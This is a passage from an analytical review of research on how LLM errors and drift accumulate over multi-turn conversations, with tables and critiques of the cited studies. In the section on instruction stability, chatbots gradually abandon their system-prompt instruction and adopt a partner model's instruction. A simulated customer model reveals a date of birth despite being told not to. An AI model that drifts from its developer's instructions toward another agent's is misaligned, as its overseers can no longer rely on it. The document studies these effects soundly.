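Suppose the share matters. Let a be the error rate after a clean history, f the share of earlier turns that were wrong, and b the strength of the response:

error rate = a + b · f

If a is 2% and b is 0.5, the error rate rises towards a/(1 − b), or 4%, and levels off. If b is 0.9 instead, the limit is 20%, but the rate is only about 9% after 100 turns. Each correct reply limits the feedback by lowering the proportion of earlier replies that contain errors.

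If the number of errors matters, correct replies dilute nothing. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a formula for this case. Each past error adds a fixed amount to the risk at every later step, so the error rate at step t is roughly

q · (1 + c)^(t−1)

where q is the error rate with a clean history and c is the effect of each past error. With q = 1% and c = 0.05, the rate is about 11% at step 50 and 98% at step 95, and the formula stops making sense soon afterwards. The paper presents it as a rough approximation and does not fit it to data.

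The results at turn 100 can't show whether new errors depend on the number of past errors or on their share of the history, because at that turn a 20% share always means about 20 errors. Comparing turns 50 and 200 with the same share of errors would help, provided the comparison also accounted for the effect of conversation length.

The error rate may also rise much more steeply with past errors than the straight line in the first formula. In Amit and colleagues' observations, when 15% of the items so far in an answer were wrong, only about half of the later items were right. If the earlier errors caused all of this, the share of wrong items would keep climbing, because about half of the new items would be wrong. The experiment with edited answers confirms that some of the link is causal, but hard questions also produce errors both early and late, so the raw figures exaggerate the effect.

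Even a large increase in the risk of error may matter little if it fades quickly. In the reasoning traces that *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) examined, the error rate was 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. If only the previous step mattered, the long-run error rate would be 3.3%, barely above the rate after a correct step, because a correct step would follow most errors. Errors would do more damage if their effects lasted, as they did in the DNA task.

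### Thinking before the answer

A thinking model is trained to write out its reasoning before it answers. Sinha and colleagues repeated the rewritten-history test with Qwen3 models in thinking mode and found no self-conditioning. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same however many of the earlier replies were wrong, even when all of them were.

The researchers offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have made the models aim for a correct answer more than for a likely continuation. The system also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn afresh. In the traces they inspected, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

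This last observation is hard to reconcile with the scoring. A model that ignored its previous total would have to add up all the numbers again, and if that total was wrong, the true sum would count as wrong under the definition of turn accuracy. So either the models did use the previous total, or this test accepted the true sum. The difference would matter to a user, because a model that correctly updates a wrong total still gives a wrong answer.

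Prompting Gemma3 models to reason step by step was not enough alone to stop them from doing worse after a history with errors. This test was less clean, because the researchers had to write artificial reasoning to go with the artificial answers.

Telling models to recheck their previous total helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context worked better, at least for the Gemma3 model with 12 billion parameters. Dropping earlier turns is easy in this task because the latest total contains everything the model needs from them, which isn't true of most conversations.

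### Thinking models with wrong drafts

Thinking does not protect models from every kind of error in the context. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems in maths, science, code and puzzles, each with one or two wrong attempts. They prompted the models to check each attempt before writing a new solution, but performance still typically dropped by 10% to 20%.

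The table shows the percentage of correct solutions on 13 problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Each model tried each problem 16 times.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 |
| Nemotron-32B | 78.4 | 61.5 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 |
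| Qwen3-8B | 45.7 | 20.2 | 11.1 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost little here, and nothing on some of the other competitions. The Qwen3 models lost a great deal, although Sinha and colleagues had found that the same family was unaffected by a history in which every answer was wrong. This is probably because a failed proof contains plausible reasoning about the problem the model has to solve, while a wrong running total is only a number.

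Cheng and colleagues tested models on the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24, and found that reading a wrong solution made a model's new solution more similar to it in structure. Telling the model explicitly that the earlier solution was wrong did not remove the effect. Some models, including the Nemotron family, recovered when their own checking found the error, but GPT-OSS-20B still performed far below its normal level.

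The drafts came from a few open models, which means many of the tested models were given another model's mistakes. But GPT-OSS-20B also got steadily worse when it repeatedly revised its own solutions, while voting over independent attempts improved its accuracy. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) reports a similar problem in small models that write code. When their failed program was in the context, 33% to 68% of their next attempts were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% when they started again without it.

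Errors can also spread within the reasoning itself. *FoE* (2026) describes how a wrong intermediate result causes others that depend on it, and how correcting one of these usually fails if the original mistake remains. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that on tasks that reward step-by-step calculation, thinking models recovered from failures two to three times as often as models trained only to follow instructions, but that they recovered less often on LogiQA2, a logic test. The running-sum result is therefore good evidence that thinking can remove self-conditioning, but not that it generally does.

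### Errors outside the conversation

Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks by reading another team's notes on AI agents' failed runs. They judged that something similar had contributed to about 48% of failures in ALFWorld (a text simulation of household tasks), 33% in WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 20% in GAIA (a set of questions for general assistants). In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These figures depend on how the researchers interpreted the notes, and an agent may also repeat a mistake because it never knew how to do the task.

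*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) collects statistics from other studies that also suggest earlier errors make later ones more likely. In SWE-agent, a system that lets a model edit code, GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Harder edits may explain part of that gap. Another study, which controlled for the model and the task, found that an agent's departure from the expected action raised the chance of another departure by 22.7 percentage points.

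Earlier mistakes can also supply useful information. *When to Intervene?* (2026) looked at agents that had recovered from one error and later made another. They recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of those of a different type. The agents may have reused their earlier fix, or some types of error may be easy to recover from every time. Partial recovery did little to help agents complete tasks. They completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none.

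In the running-sum task, the total exists only in the conversation, so correcting the history fully corrects the error. But an agent's mistake may also have changed something outside the conversation, such as a file or a booking. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, studied 319 cases in which an agent had entered a wrong value in a plan, such as the wrong venue for an event. They changed the record of what had happened, left the plan as it was, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over.

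When the researchers added a note that identified the mistake and gave the right value, the new agent got 66% of the remaining entries right, compared with 51% after an uninformative note of the same length. When they rewrote the record to show that the first agent had entered the right value, accuracy fell from 50% to 44%. The two edits also differed in other ways, such as whether the information came from the user or from the agent's own past action. Even so, the second result shows that a clean history can do harm if it hides an error that still needs fixing.

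### Errors in recorded conversations

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, looked for errors that carry over in recorded conversations between people and chatbots. In one conversation, a user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and later asked for code that used t-SNE instead. When its earlier reply was in the context, the model copied a setting from the UMAP code into the t-SNE code, which caused a bug. The model wrote correct t-SNE code when that reply was left out.

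They also tested four models, including GPT-5.2, with different versions of the conversation history, and used GPT-5 to judge the answers. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often produced answers as good as those with the full history, or better. Removing the whole history, including the user's messages, made answers much worse. The comparison doesn't isolate errors in the earlier replies as the cause, because a summary also removes irrelevant detail and shortens the context.

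These conversations are closer to ordinary use than a running sum, but the users' messages were recorded beforehand, so they could not respond to the model's new answers. In a live chat, a user could have pointed out the bug in the next message, or pasted the faulty code into their project and asked for more. The running-sum task has no user to notice a wrong total.

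## What happens when the user's input changes

The user in the running-sum task wants the same thing on every turn, but people who talk to chatbots add requirements, correct themselves and use words in their own way. A model with frozen weights can adapt to these changes only through its context, so how well it adapts depends on how well the context can override what the model learned in training.

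### Adapting through the context

Suppose a physiotherapist plans appointments with a chatbot and writes, "When I say biweekly, I mean twice a week." Many people use the word to mean every two weeks. A model can adapt to her meaning from the context alone, which is called in-context learning. If she then asks for a biweekly schedule for March, a model that has adapted will list about nine appointments instead of two.

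A common way to understand it is as updating on evidence. Training supplies starting odds for what people usually mean, and the conversation supplies evidence about this particular user. Bayes' rule combines them:

new odds = starting odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one reading than under the other. If 80% of people who write "biweekly" mean every two weeks, the odds are 4 to 1 against the physiotherapist's meaning, twice a week. She doesn't define the word but mentions that a patient's next biweekly session is three days after the last one. If that remark is eight times as likely from someone who means twice a week, the odds become 2 to 1 in favour of her meaning, a probability of 67%. A definition might instead have a ratio of 1,000, which would bring the probability to 99.6%.

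The same evidence has little effect against a strong default. If the starting odds are 10,000 to 1 against an unusual reading, the remark about the next session raises that reading's probability from 0.01% to 0.08%, and even the definition raises it only to 9%.

An ideal predictor would behave this way, but a trained model may weigh evidence badly. The account also poses a problem for the pessimistic argument, because evidence about the user accumulates during a conversation, so mismatch should shrink. However, the context also contains the model's own replies, which add no new information about what the user wants.

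In philosophy of language, common ground is the information that both sides of a conversation take as shared. Sterken and Kirkpatrick give the example of John, who believes that Jones murdered Smith, and Mary, who believes that Brown did. Whenever they talk about "the murderer of Smith", each learns something about a different man, until they discover the disagreement. Similarly, a chatbot that misreads "biweekly" could plan a month of appointments on the wrong schedule before the user notices.

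Current models adapt within a session, though not always cleanly. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) tested agents whose required group of tools changed partway through the work. After a change to a group that was new to the session, the required group's share was only 34% for Claude Opus 4.8, because the agent used the right tools but added others. GPT-5.5 showed a similar pattern. When the requirement returned to the first group, the share for Claude Opus 4.8 was 97%. These averages come from only six runs. The difference may be because the history already contained a record of the first group working.

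### A conversation set in the past

A time period is a good test of whether context can override a model's default, because people usually mention it once and then take it for granted. If a user asks who Britain's prime minister was in 2012 and then asks "Who was the deputy prime minister at that time?", they still mean 2012. A model that names the deputy prime minister of 2025 has answered for the wrong year.

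For *Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models*, Atri, Johnson and Hartvigsen (2026) built about 1.47 million chains of such questions. They used templates and dated facts from Wikidata, a public database, so they knew the correct answer for each period and for 2025. Chains had two to eleven questions, and most had two. The first question set the period and wasn't scored. The researchers instructed the models to keep to that period unless the user changed it.

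Nine models answered chains of questions under three conditions. In the first, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with correct ones. In the second, the model read its own earlier answers, right or wrong. In the third, it saw only the current question. The table shows the accuracy of two of the models on the last question in a chain, in percent.

| Model and condition | 2 questions | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
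|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4, correct history | 51.8 | 54.0 | 54.8 | 53.1 | 49.8 |
| ChatGPT-4, own history | 35.2 | 32.1 | 28.1 | 12.1 | – |
| ChatGPT-4, question only | 16.6 | 16.2 | 15.6 | 15.1 | 13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, correct history | 44.8 | 46.2 | 47.0 | 45.2 | 41.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, own history | 26.6 | 23.6 | 19.4 | 8.3 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, question only | 11.9 | 11.6 | 11.0 | 10.1 | 9.2 |

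Accuracy fell sharply as chains got longer when the history contained the model's own answers, but hardly changed when the history was correct. For ChatGPT-4, the gap between the two conditions grew from 17 points in chains of two questions to 41 points in chains of five. In chains of five, five of the nine models did worse with their own history than with no history at all. With its own history, no model got every follow-up question right in more than 1.5% of chains.

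Atri and colleagues conclude that errors about time accumulate. The widening gap supports this, but the curves for each condition are harder to interpret because long chains contain different kinds of questions from short ones. For example, many chains of four or five questions are about whether something stayed true throughout a period. The exact figures also need caution because the paper gives two different accuracies, 48% and 19%, for the small model Qwen-2.5-7B on two-question chains with a correct history.

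### More knowledge and more present-day answers

Atri and colleagues counted how often a model gave the 2025 answer when the correct answer for the period was different. They call this drift. The models with the most factual knowledge often drifted most.

| Model | Correct answers, correct history | 2025 answers, correct history | 2025 answers, own history | 2025 answers, question only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
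| ChatGPT-4 | 44.1% | 16.3% | 21.5% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.4% | 19.7% | 25.4% | 32.8% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 32.3% | 22.6% | 28.4% | 34.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 30.6% | 4.2% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 29.2% | 6.6% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 27.7% | 8.4% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 25.3% | 2.2% | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.7% | 8.1% | 0.8% | 1.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 23.4% | 2.2% | 0.2% | 0.9% |

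The paper calls this a paradox of scale and suggests that a model that has memorised the present more firmly is harder to move away from it. The table only partly supports this. The large difference is between the three commercial models and the six open ones, and among the commercial models the most accurate one gave the fewest 2025 answers. DeepSeek-V3 is far larger than the other open models but did not stand out. A simpler explanation is that a model can give the 2025 answer only if it has learned it, and a model that has learned neither answer will make some other mistake.

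The claim that present-day answers were the main type of error doesn't fit the open models. They got about 70% or more of the follow-up questions wrong, but gave the present-day (2025) answer in fewer than 10% of the cases where that answer would have been wrong.

The three commercial models provide the best evidence that context and defaults compete. A correct history lowered their rate of 2025 answers by 12 or 13 points compared with the question alone, but the rate was still 16% to 23%. The context changed the models' behaviour without any change to their weights, but it did not fully override the default. With a correct history, the rate of 2025 answers also rose steadily with position, from 6.4% at the first follow-up question to 9.7% from the fifth onwards. The increase was less than a point per question and showed no sign of accelerating.

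The models may have lost track of the year, but they also may not have known the historical facts. Many of the questions are obscure, such as where a particular dentistry researcher worked in 2005. Qwen-2.5-7B did worst on chains in which the second question explicitly named a new year. It answered 2.7% of those correctly, compared with 41% when the year stayed the same. Forgetting the date can't explain that failure, because the date was in the question. The model either didn't know the answer or ignored the new year.

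The results also don't show that frozen weights cause the problem. A model retrained yesterday would have a more recent default, but it might be no better at answering questions about 2012.

### Knowledge that goes out of date

Outdated knowledge is a different source of mismatch. In the experiment above, the training data contains information about the world of 2012, and the model has to select it. If a minister takes office after the training data ends, the model can't retrieve the name from its weights, however closely it attends to the conversation.

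The two problems can also be mistaken for each other. A model whose training data ends in 2023 may treat 2023 as the present. If an office has a new holder by 2025, the model's default answer is wrong for both 2012 and 2025, and Atri and colleagues' measure counts it as an ordinary error. The measure therefore probably misses some of the pull towards learned defaults in older models.

Mismatch from outdated knowledge grows with the time since training, not the length of the conversation. If 10% of the offices that users ask about get a new holder each year, about 10% of a model's answers are out of date one year after training and 19% after two. That share barely changes over a single afternoon. In the loop formula, outdated knowledge adds to the new mismatch m on each turn that depends on it but doesn't by itself raise the gain. One year after training, twenty unrelated questions about these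 offices would produce about two wrong answers, wherever they came in the conversation.

The errors spread only if later turns build on them. A user who asks for a letter to a minister, then a summary of the minister's views, then a list of likely objections could get three replies about the wrong person. The user can correct this by supplying the new name, or a search tool can add a recent article to the context. This works only if the model uses the new text instead of its default.

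Measuring the effect requires questions whose answers changed after training. Seegmiller and Preum's comparison of prompts from different periods doesn't isolate this effect, because what people ask can change while the facts stay the same.

### One request in several messages

The most influential experiments on changing input keep the facts and the user's aim fixed. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), the user knows what they want from the start but reveals it bit by bit.

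In one of their maths problems, a boy called Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while two melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to find how long he needs to get to 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. The researchers split the problem into five pieces. The user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then mentions his sister, his speed, the target of 60 and finally the melting.

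A model that answers after the fourth piece will say three hours, which is reasonable at that point. When it learns about the melting, it should start the calculation again. It might instead adjust the old answer, reasoning that 24 snowballs melt in three hours and that making 24 more takes 1.2 hours, for a total of 4.2 hours. This total is wrong because snowballs keep melting during the extra 1.2 hours.

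Laban and colleagues split 600 requests from six tasks into pieces and ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. GPT-4o-mini played the user, choosing which piece to reveal next and rewording it to fit the conversation. The tested model could try to answer on every turn and received credit for its best attempt, which gave it an advantage over a model with only one try.

To check that splitting and rewording had not damaged the requests, the researchers also put all the pieces into one message as a list. These are the average scores for GPT-4.1, out of 100.

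| Task | Original request | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Commands to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Maths problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries of documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all the models, scores with the pieces in one message were 95% of those for the original request. With one piece per turn, they fell by 39% on average. The one-message version is an important control because some problems may change meaning when split, which would usually lower its score as well. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) checked the 103 split maths problems, excluded 17 that either seemed to have changed meaning or repeated their own earlier material, and drew 48 of the rest for its experiment.

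The drop occurred on requests where each new piece could change the whole answer. Having multiple turns was not enough to cause it. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a ten-sentence document about as well when it arrived two sentences at a time as when they received it all at once. In that task, new sentences didn't require them to change the ones they had already translated.

### Lower ability and lower reliability

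Laban and colleagues ran each request ten times to find out what kind of failure explained the average. They defined a model's ability on a request as its 90th-percentile score, roughly its best result, and its unreliability as the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. When the request arrived one piece at a time, ability fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%. Good and bad runs of the same request then typically differed by about 50 points.

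The division between ability and reliability is easy to over-interpret because four of the six tasks score each run as either 0 or 100. If a model solves a request in all ten runs, its ability is 100 and its unreliability is 0. If it solves the request in only six, its ability is still 100 but its unreliability rises to 100. A general fall in the chance of success therefore appears almost entirely as lower reliability. Still, the models had not become unable to solve a fixed set of requests, since they usually succeeded in some runs.

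Randomness in choosing tokens explains only part of the variation. When the original request was in one message, setting the temperature to zero reduced the gap for GPT-4o from 18 points to 3. In the split conversations, a gap of about 30 points remained even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. Commercial models can still vary in their output at temperature zero, and Laban and colleagues argue that a difference of one token in an early turn can lead to a very different conversation. If so, these conversations can amplify small deviations, at least for a few turns.

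### Assumptions the model doesn't revise

The damage seems to start when the model answers too early. In the code and maths tasks, the average score was 30.9 for conversations in which the model first tried to answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it first tried in the last fifth. This is a correlation, and the type of request may influence both the timing and the score. But the pattern fits the snowball example, where a model that answers early has to assume that nothing melts.

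Later attempts also tended to get longer. In four tasks, final answers were 20% to 300% longer when the request was split across several messages than when it was given in one, as if the models had added to earlier attempts without removing what no longer applied.

In another test, the user repeated every piece of information in one message at the end of a split conversation, and the model tried again. According to the 2026 conference version of Laban and colleagues' paper, this message also told the model that its earlier solutions were wrong. GPT-4o scored 76.6, compared with 59.1 without the repetition and 90.9 when the same list came at the start of a fresh conversation. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 66.5, 50.4 and 84.4. Both models had all the information in the latest message, so the remaining loss of 14 to 18 points probably came from the earlier exchange. This resembles the self-conditioning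 that Sinha and colleagues measured, although the old attempts also made the context longer.

To test whether the loss keeps growing with more turns, the researchers divided each of 31 requests into different numbers of pieces, from two to eight, while keeping the task the same. The table shows the gap between good and bad runs, in points.

| Number of pieces | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
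| GPT-4o | 19 | 49 | 46 | 65 | 65 | 62 | 68 | 71 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32 | 45 | 65 | 58 | 53 | 59 | 56 | 56 |

The gap grew mostly over the first few divisions, then stayed level for GPT-4o-mini and rose slowly for GPT-4o. This looks more like leveling off than compounding, though the gap can't exceed 100 points and eight turns is a short conversation. The requests were also more complex than average, which may have made the first division unusually harmful.

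### Silence as agreement

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame the interaction between user and model instead of the model's reliability. They divide the probability of a reply into two parts:

P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(reply | intent) · P(intent | conversation)

The sum covers everything the user might want. The first factor is how well the model solves a known problem. A model can be excellent at this and still fail because it has misjudged which problem the user has. Liu and colleagues argue that when the conversation doesn't make the user's problem clear, a frozen model falls back on what an average user would want. They also defend early answers as sensible, because training rewards helpfulness and users dislike a chatbot that keeps asking questions.

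The simulated users in these experiments usually don't object when the model makes a wrong assumption. They just supply the next piece of information, and the model may take this as approval. Suppose the model starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of a wrong reading, and assumes that users object to wrong readings 80% of the time and never to right ones. It would then treat silence as five times as likely after a right reading as after a wrong one, and after three turns without an objection it would be 99.8% sure of its mistake. If users actually object to wrong readings only 10% of the time, the same three turns justify only 85% confidence. Such a model would become overconfident because it expects users to object more often than they do.

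Liu and colleagues also claim that larger or better-trained models can't solve the problem, because the necessary information is missing from the conversation. Information is missing in the early turns, which can explain why a model guesses wrong. But by the last turn of a split conversation, the model has every piece, and the same models usually succeed when they receive the pieces as a list, so missing information can't explain why the model sticks to its guess. Liu and colleagues also say that models of all sizes lose about 60% of their performance, which seems to be a misreading, since the models in Laban and colleagues' table kept roughly 60%.

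### Newer models and changes of mind

More recent models still have trouble with split requests. Liu and colleagues report the effect in GPT-5.2 and in a reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), untreated models' performance fell by at least 31%. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated its six tasks with models from GPT-5 onward and found the average drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

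The improvement may be even smaller than it looks. According to the article, the new drop is measured against giving all the pieces in one message, whereas the original 39% drop was measured against the unsplit request. Measured against the pieces in one message, the original drop would have been about 36%.

How much thinking before answering helps is uncertain. The two reasoning models in the original experiment, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost as much performance as the others, and reasoning models' replies were a third longer, which left more room for assumptions. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a newer test of long dialogues, found that thinking raised scores by 7 to 14 points in all five model families that could switch it on and off. The gains were smallest where the model had to hold back from acting too soon. Thinking may therefore help a model keep track of a conversation without stopping it from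 answering too early.

In these split-request experiments, the user never changes their mind. The pieces don't contradict each other, so the model only has to discard its own assumptions. If Jay decides that 40 snowballs are enough, the old target of 60 remains in the context as something the user actually said, and the model has to treat it as outdated. The Decoder reports that Laban expects steeper drops with users who change their minds, but this is conjecture.

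Real users might also do better than simulated ones, because they can object. "No, you forgot that they melt" is much stronger evidence of a mistake than a bare remark about melting. Laban and colleagues inspected their simulated conversations and found that the simulated user rarely made such corrections.

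## Whether drift grows or levels off over many turns

A model can end a conversation with the same score whether it moved a little further from the user's goal on every turn or made one wrong assumption early and stuck to it. Researchers have to measure the model turn by turn to tell these apart, and whether they find that drift grows or levels off depends heavily on what they measure.

### Divergence from a reference model

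Dongre and colleagues define drift as the KL divergence, at each turn, between a tested model and their reference model, GPT-4.1. They describe its course with a recurrence, written here with s for the systematic push at a given level of divergence:

D(t+1) = D(t) + s(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t)

D(t) is the divergence at turn t, η is random variation, and δ is the effect of a corrective step such as a reminder. If s is negative when the divergence is high, it acts as a restoring force, and the divergence settles around a level D*, which they call a contextual equilibrium. They also give a bound on the distance from that level:

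|D(t) − D*| ≤ λ^t · |D(0) − D*| + (ε − δ̄)/(1 − λ)

Here ε is the largest random variation, δ̄ is the average effect of reminders, and λ is the share of the distance that survives each turn, much like the gain. The bound assumes that λ is below one, so it can't show that drift levels off. It also fails when reminders are stronger than the noise. With λ = 0.5, ε = 1 and δ̄ = 2, the right-hand side falls toward −2, but a distance can't be negative. Dongre and colleagues call the result illustrative, so the evidence that drift levels off has to come from their experiments.

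In one task, a model had to rewrite a passage on each of eight turns, always using exactly three bullet points, a formal academic tone and 100 to 200 words. From the second turn on, the user made requests that conflicted with these rules, starting with a more conversational tone and then a personal anecdote. In an example from the paper, the small model Llama 3.1 8B exceeded the word limit on turns two and three, then kept to it again after a reminder.

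The other task was more realistic, but the tested models played the customers instead of the assistant. The customers wanted to exchange a product or book a flight, and the assistant's side stayed fixed. One simulated customer revealed a date of birth despite instructions not to. The results therefore show how well a model stays in character as a user, which may differ from how well it performs as an assistant.

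Divergence didn't climb steadily in either task. For the simulated customers, it averaged between 5.8 and 6.9, depending on the model. Reminders of the goal at turns four and seven lowered these averages by 6% to 12%. They also raised another model's ratings of the replies from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of five. Another table in the paper lists divergences below 0.6 and ratings above four for what seems to be the same comparison, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

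### What eight turns can establish

The evidence for a restoring force comes from fitting the change between turns as a + b·D. The table shows the results for the rewriting task, with the gain calculated as 1 + b.

| Model | Reminders | Estimated level D* | Slope b | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 1.8 | −0.96 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 0.6 | −1.25 | −0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 14.8 | −1.05 | −0.05 |
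| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | 15.7 | −1.01 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 20.4 | −1.43 | −0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 17.6 | −2.44 | −1.44 |

All six slopes are negative, and three are within 0.05 of −1, the slope that unrelated random numbers produce. Dongre and colleagues take the negative slopes as a sign that something pulls the models back, but random numbers produce them without any pull. When someone rolls a die repeatedly, a lower number usually follows a six and a higher number usually follows a one. The simplest reading is that the divergence was about as high at the start as at the end and varied randomly in between.

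If so, most of the measured divergence is a persistent difference in word choice between the two models, rather than drift. The Llama models and GPT-4.1 also split text into different tokens, which makes their probabilities hard to compare.

The last row shows that the individual slopes are weak evidence. With a gain of −1.44, a deviation of one nat above the level would become 1.44 nats below it on the next turn, and about 39 nats after ten turns. Such a system would be unstable and would not settle at an equilibrium. More likely, the fit has too few data points. The paper's rank correlations are all values that exactly seven data points can produce, which matches the seven changes in an eight-turn curve. In such a short series, the fitted slope tends to be negative even when deviations never fade, because only lower points can follow the highest one.

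The data rule out rapid growth but not slow growth. A divergence of 15 nats that rose by 10% a turn would have reached 29 by turn eight, which would stand out. But for the 70-billion-parameter model, the scatter from turn to turn was about four nats, enough to obscure a steady rise of one nat a turn over eight turns. At that rate, the divergence would pass 100 nats by turn 100. The experiment found a plateau over a short conversation, but whether that plateau is an equilibrium remains open.

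Reminders didn't always help here either. The estimated level fell for GPT-4.1 and the smaller Llama model but rose slightly for the larger one.

### What a drifting reference would hide

GPT-4.1 reads the same history as the tested model, so the same pressures act on both. Suppose a user repeatedly asks for informality. Both models start out keeping a formal tone in 95% of replies, but by turn eight the tested model does so in 60% and GPT-4.1 in 65%. For tone alone, the divergence at turn eight is about 0.005 nats, so the measure would show almost no drift, even though both models are now informal in more than a third of their replies.

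GPT-4.1 is given the original goal each time, which should keep it somewhat steady. But it was also one of the models whose scores dropped sharply when Laban and colleagues spread a request over several turns. Dongre and colleagues defend their choice of GPT-4.1 by reporting that it hardly diverged from itself, with values below 0.05 over ten turns, but elsewhere in the paper the figure is 0.7 or 1.8. Even a value of zero would not show that GPT-4.1 doesn't drift, since a model that drifts always agrees with an identical copy that drifts in the same way.

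The judging model's scores have a related weakness, because the judge used GPT-4.1's reply as the ideal answer. A fixed rule, such as a program that counts bullet points, would be a better measure.

### Instructions that lose their hold

Li, Liu and colleagues used rules of that kind in an earlier experiment, reported in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024). They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, the developer's instruction at the start of the context. One might have to answer in French and the other to be joyful in every reply. The researchers wrote 100 such prompts, each with a short program that scored a reply from zero to one, for example by estimating the probability that it was in French.

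Researchers tested a chatbot at a given round by replacing its partner's latest message with a test question and scoring the answer. They left the original conversation unchanged, so the tests couldn't influence later rounds. On average across 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B followed its own instruction less and less over eight rounds. It also gradually began to follow its partner's instruction, which it could only have picked up from the partner's messages.

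Li and colleagues examined attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one, as a possible cause of drift. In a smaller Llama 2 model, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed roughly level while the chatbot wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between replies. If the longer text had simply diluted attention, the share would have declined smoothly. The pattern suggests that the partner's text caused most of the drop, although the declines in attention and in adherence to the prompt could also have a common cause.

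They then raised the prompt's share of attention from π to π^k, with k below one. At k = 0.5, a share of 10% becomes 32%. This made the chatbot follow its instruction better, which supports their explanation, but it also did worse on a test of general knowledge. Repeating the system prompt during the conversation helped too, especially in later rounds. Both chatbots they tested for drift, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Still, the results show a decline that a comparison between two models reading the same text might have missed.

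### Changed answers after ten rounds of debate

Newer models can also change their answers often. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that studied repeated rewriting, report a "54.7% shift" in GPT-5's stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussion. The percentage measures how often GPT-5 switched between two fixed answers, A and B, not how far its opinions moved.

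The questions were moral dilemmas and requests that might be unsafe. In one dilemma, street artists want to perform with loudspeakers while their permits are stuck in a backlog, and the model must choose whether to let them go ahead or enforce the rules. After its first choice, the model debated the question with another model that took the opposite side, then chose again. On a separate scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5's answers moved an average of 29 points away from the side it had started on.

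The researchers picked questions on which the models disagreed, where a change of mind is most likely, so the figure is weak evidence about GPT-5's opinions in general. A change also isn't necessarily a fault, because the dilemmas had no obviously correct answer and a model that never responded to a good argument would be a poor partner for discussion. Geng and colleagues note that Claude Sonnet 4 often refused the unsafe requests and tended to convince its partner that they were harmful. Some of the changes may therefore have made the partner more cautious.

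The percentages are not adjusted for answers that would have changed without any debate. When asked the same question twice, a model that picks A 60% of the time gives two different answers in 48% of cases, and a model that picks A 90% of the time does so in 18%. Asking each question twice in fresh conversations would show how much of the 54.7% is noise.

The other conditions give a little evidence about whether drift grows or levels off. Models also answered 51 questions about US politics before and after reading a long book or speech, or researching the topic on the web. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed.

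| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
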